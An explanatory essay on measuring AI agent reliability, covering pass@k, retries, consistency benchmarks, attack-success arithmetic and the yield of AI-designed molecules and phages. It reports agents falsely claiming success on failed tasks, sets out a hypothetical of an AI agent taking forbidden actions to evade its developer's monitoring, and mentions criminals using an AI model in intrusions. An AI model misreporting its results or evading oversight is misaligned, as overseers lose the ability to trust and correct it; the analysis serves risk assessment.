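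The falling risk may not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and an agent always completes them, while on the other half it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. Its success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 56.25% on three-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to be 17% in the second hour and only 10% in the third, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a risk that really falls, or even from one that rises.

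Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when it becomes part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that multiplying together success rates measured on separate steps may overestimate how often a model completes the whole task.

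Recovering from errors raises an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps, notices 80% of its failed steps, and tries each of those once more. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%. The agent completes all 20 steps 79% of the time, compared with 36% if it never noticed its mistakes.

Current agents often fail to notice their failures, or at least to report them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that 16 models falsely claimed success in 27% of runs on average. This rose to 61% when the tasks combined several hazards, such as faulty tools and planted instructions. In most of the runs that ended with the wrong result, the agent still reported success.

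### Retries that fail in the same way

The formula for pass@k assumes that each try is independent, and it can give a badly wrong answer if someone applies it to an average over many tasks. A model that averages 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 50 tries would solve 92% of them. It might also always solve 5% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case 50 tries would still solve 5%.

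Real agents fall between these extremes. In an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. In another analysis, the task length at which a model had an even chance of succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Under Ord's original model, which assumes a constant risk that is the same for every task, it would have been four times shorter. Both success and failure on a task tend to repeat, so agents are more reliable than the simple formula predicts, but retries are less useful.

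*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical decisions, gives a clear case. On one class of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts was equal to its share solved all three times, so two retries added nothing. On another class, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right three times out of three. (That alone would allow for occasional successes, but the benchmark's developers report that the failures recurred.)

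An attacker can make retries more independent by rewording the request, changing the tools or switching to another model. A tester who repeats one prompt 50 times may therefore underestimate what 50 varied attempts would achieve. Testers can also mistake test cases for attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises putting the number of test cases for a single program into the formula, since a program that passes only one of many tests has not succeeded.

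An AI system can produce difficult and novel results repeatedly. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports eight independent trials of an agent on a famous geometry problem. The agent had no web search, and its model was released before any AI disproof was public. All eight trials produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, and the proofs differed from one another. With only eight trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 63%. The researchers also chose this problem after OpenAI had announced a solution, so the result does not show how often the agent would succeed on open problems in general.

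### Consistency of agents in 2026

The largest gaps between occasional and dependable success come from a test of office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes.

| Model | Average success | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
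|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. With a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It must therefore have been almost certain to solve a large share of the tasks and much less likely to solve the others, which makes it more like System A than System B.

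The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra's average of 58.3% was only slightly higher than Kimi-K3's and ranked fifth among the models that Li and colleagues had not trained. But the model ranked second on tasks solved all 20 times. A company that wants to leave refunds to an agent should care more about the latter ranking, because a correct refund on the next try does not undo a wrong one.

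On average, about 80% of the failures involved trouble with tools. Agents did not recover after a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. This suggests that better recovery could make agents much more reliable even if the models' best work did not improve.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant work and customer service, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended assistant tasks. The models handled technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was phrased differently.

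The score combines several properties, including how well a model predicts its own failures. Its measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This is useful to a company that wants predictable software, but it can mislead anyone looking for dangerous capability. A model that goes from never completing an attack to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0, so the most worrying kind of progress looks like a decline.

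Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. The scoring may also help to explain the result, because a small model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

### Which figure matters for which danger

An attacker who can retry freely and recognise success, such as someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program, needs only a high pass@k. For this attacker, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is almost as useful as one that succeeds 90% of the time, though it takes an average of 20 tries per success instead of 1.1.

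Other operations allow only one attempt. An intruder in a closely watched network may lose access after a single mistake. If an operation there has ten steps that must all succeed, and each is 90% reliable, it will fail about two times out of three. Similarly, if an AI agent trying to evade its developer's monitoring took 100 forbidden actions, each with a 99% chance of going unnoticed, it would escape notice completely only 37% of the time.

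Most attacks are somewhere in between, because a failure might alert the defender. Suppose each failed try has a probability d of ending the operation, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

because each try ends the operation either by succeeding, with probability p, or by failing and being caught, with probability (1 − p) × d.

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | 5% success per try | 90% success per try |
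|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 21% | 98% |
| 100% | 5% | 90% |

The two attackers are nearly equally likely to succeed when the defender rarely notices failures, but the reliable attacker is 18 times as likely to succeed when the defender always notices them. Better monitoring therefore becomes less effective at stopping systems as they become more reliable.

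A system too unreliable for ordinary business can still be dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person checks the output before using it. Criminals can check output too. Claude invented credentials, so the GTG-1002 operators had to check its output, which slowed them down but did not stop them from breaking into several organisations.

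A high pass@k can also be an early warning. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between average success and pass@k as solutions that a model can already produce, but not consistently. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make those solutions more common. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks like theirs, its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and a smaller model's rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. The framework paper cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training, so a low figure does not guarantee that the model's successor will be equally limited.

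### Yield and the cost of checking

Retries are free only if checking them is free. The share of a system's outputs that turn out to be real is its yield, and it determines how much each real result costs:

cost per real result = (cost of generating one output + cost of checking it) / yield

Suppose a model writes attack scripts for $1 each, testing one also costs $1, and 2% of them work. Each working script then costs $100 on average. If the output were a biological design that still cost $1 to generate but $500 to build and test, a working one would cost $25,050 at the same success rate. Making the model free to run would save only $50, whereas doubling the success rate would halve the total. When checking is expensive, the number of outputs a model can generate is a very poor predictor of how many useful results anyone will get.

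The best-known large count in this area comes from a 2022 paper by researchers at a drug-discovery company. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that their model generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new substances.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules in that work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model and how many candidates it would then propose, but not that those candidates were toxic. The known weapons are some evidence that the search was heading in a dangerous direction, though they were not new discoveries. The yield among the new molecules is unknown. A laboratory that could make and test ten molecules a day would need about 11 years to get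 through 40,000.

An attacker would need only one item on the list that works, so a low yield would not make the list harmless. But someone would still have to find out which one works and then make it, and the six hours of computing do not include either step.

Researchers measured the yield for AI-designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes the project, and *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts. The models generated thousands of genomes, from which the team selected 302 with the help of computer filters. The team managed to build 285 of these, and 16 worked in the laboratory.

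The yield was therefore 5.6% of the genomes built, 5.3% of those selected, and less than 1% of everything the models generated. A headline could truthfully report thousands of generated genomes or 16 working ones. The 16 are much better evidence of ability because a laboratory confirmed each one, and because a single error can stop a whole genome from working.

Genomes closer to natural ones were also more likely to work, and 46% of those in the most similar group did. A developer could therefore report a higher yield just by asking for less novel designs, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of how novel the designs are.

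According to CAS, a chemical information service, building and testing designs is now a bigger obstacle than computing them. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers have to build and test grows much faster than the computation needed to model them. Cheaper computing would add to the thousands of candidates, but the number of working phages would still depend mainly on the share of designs that work and on how many a laboratory could test.
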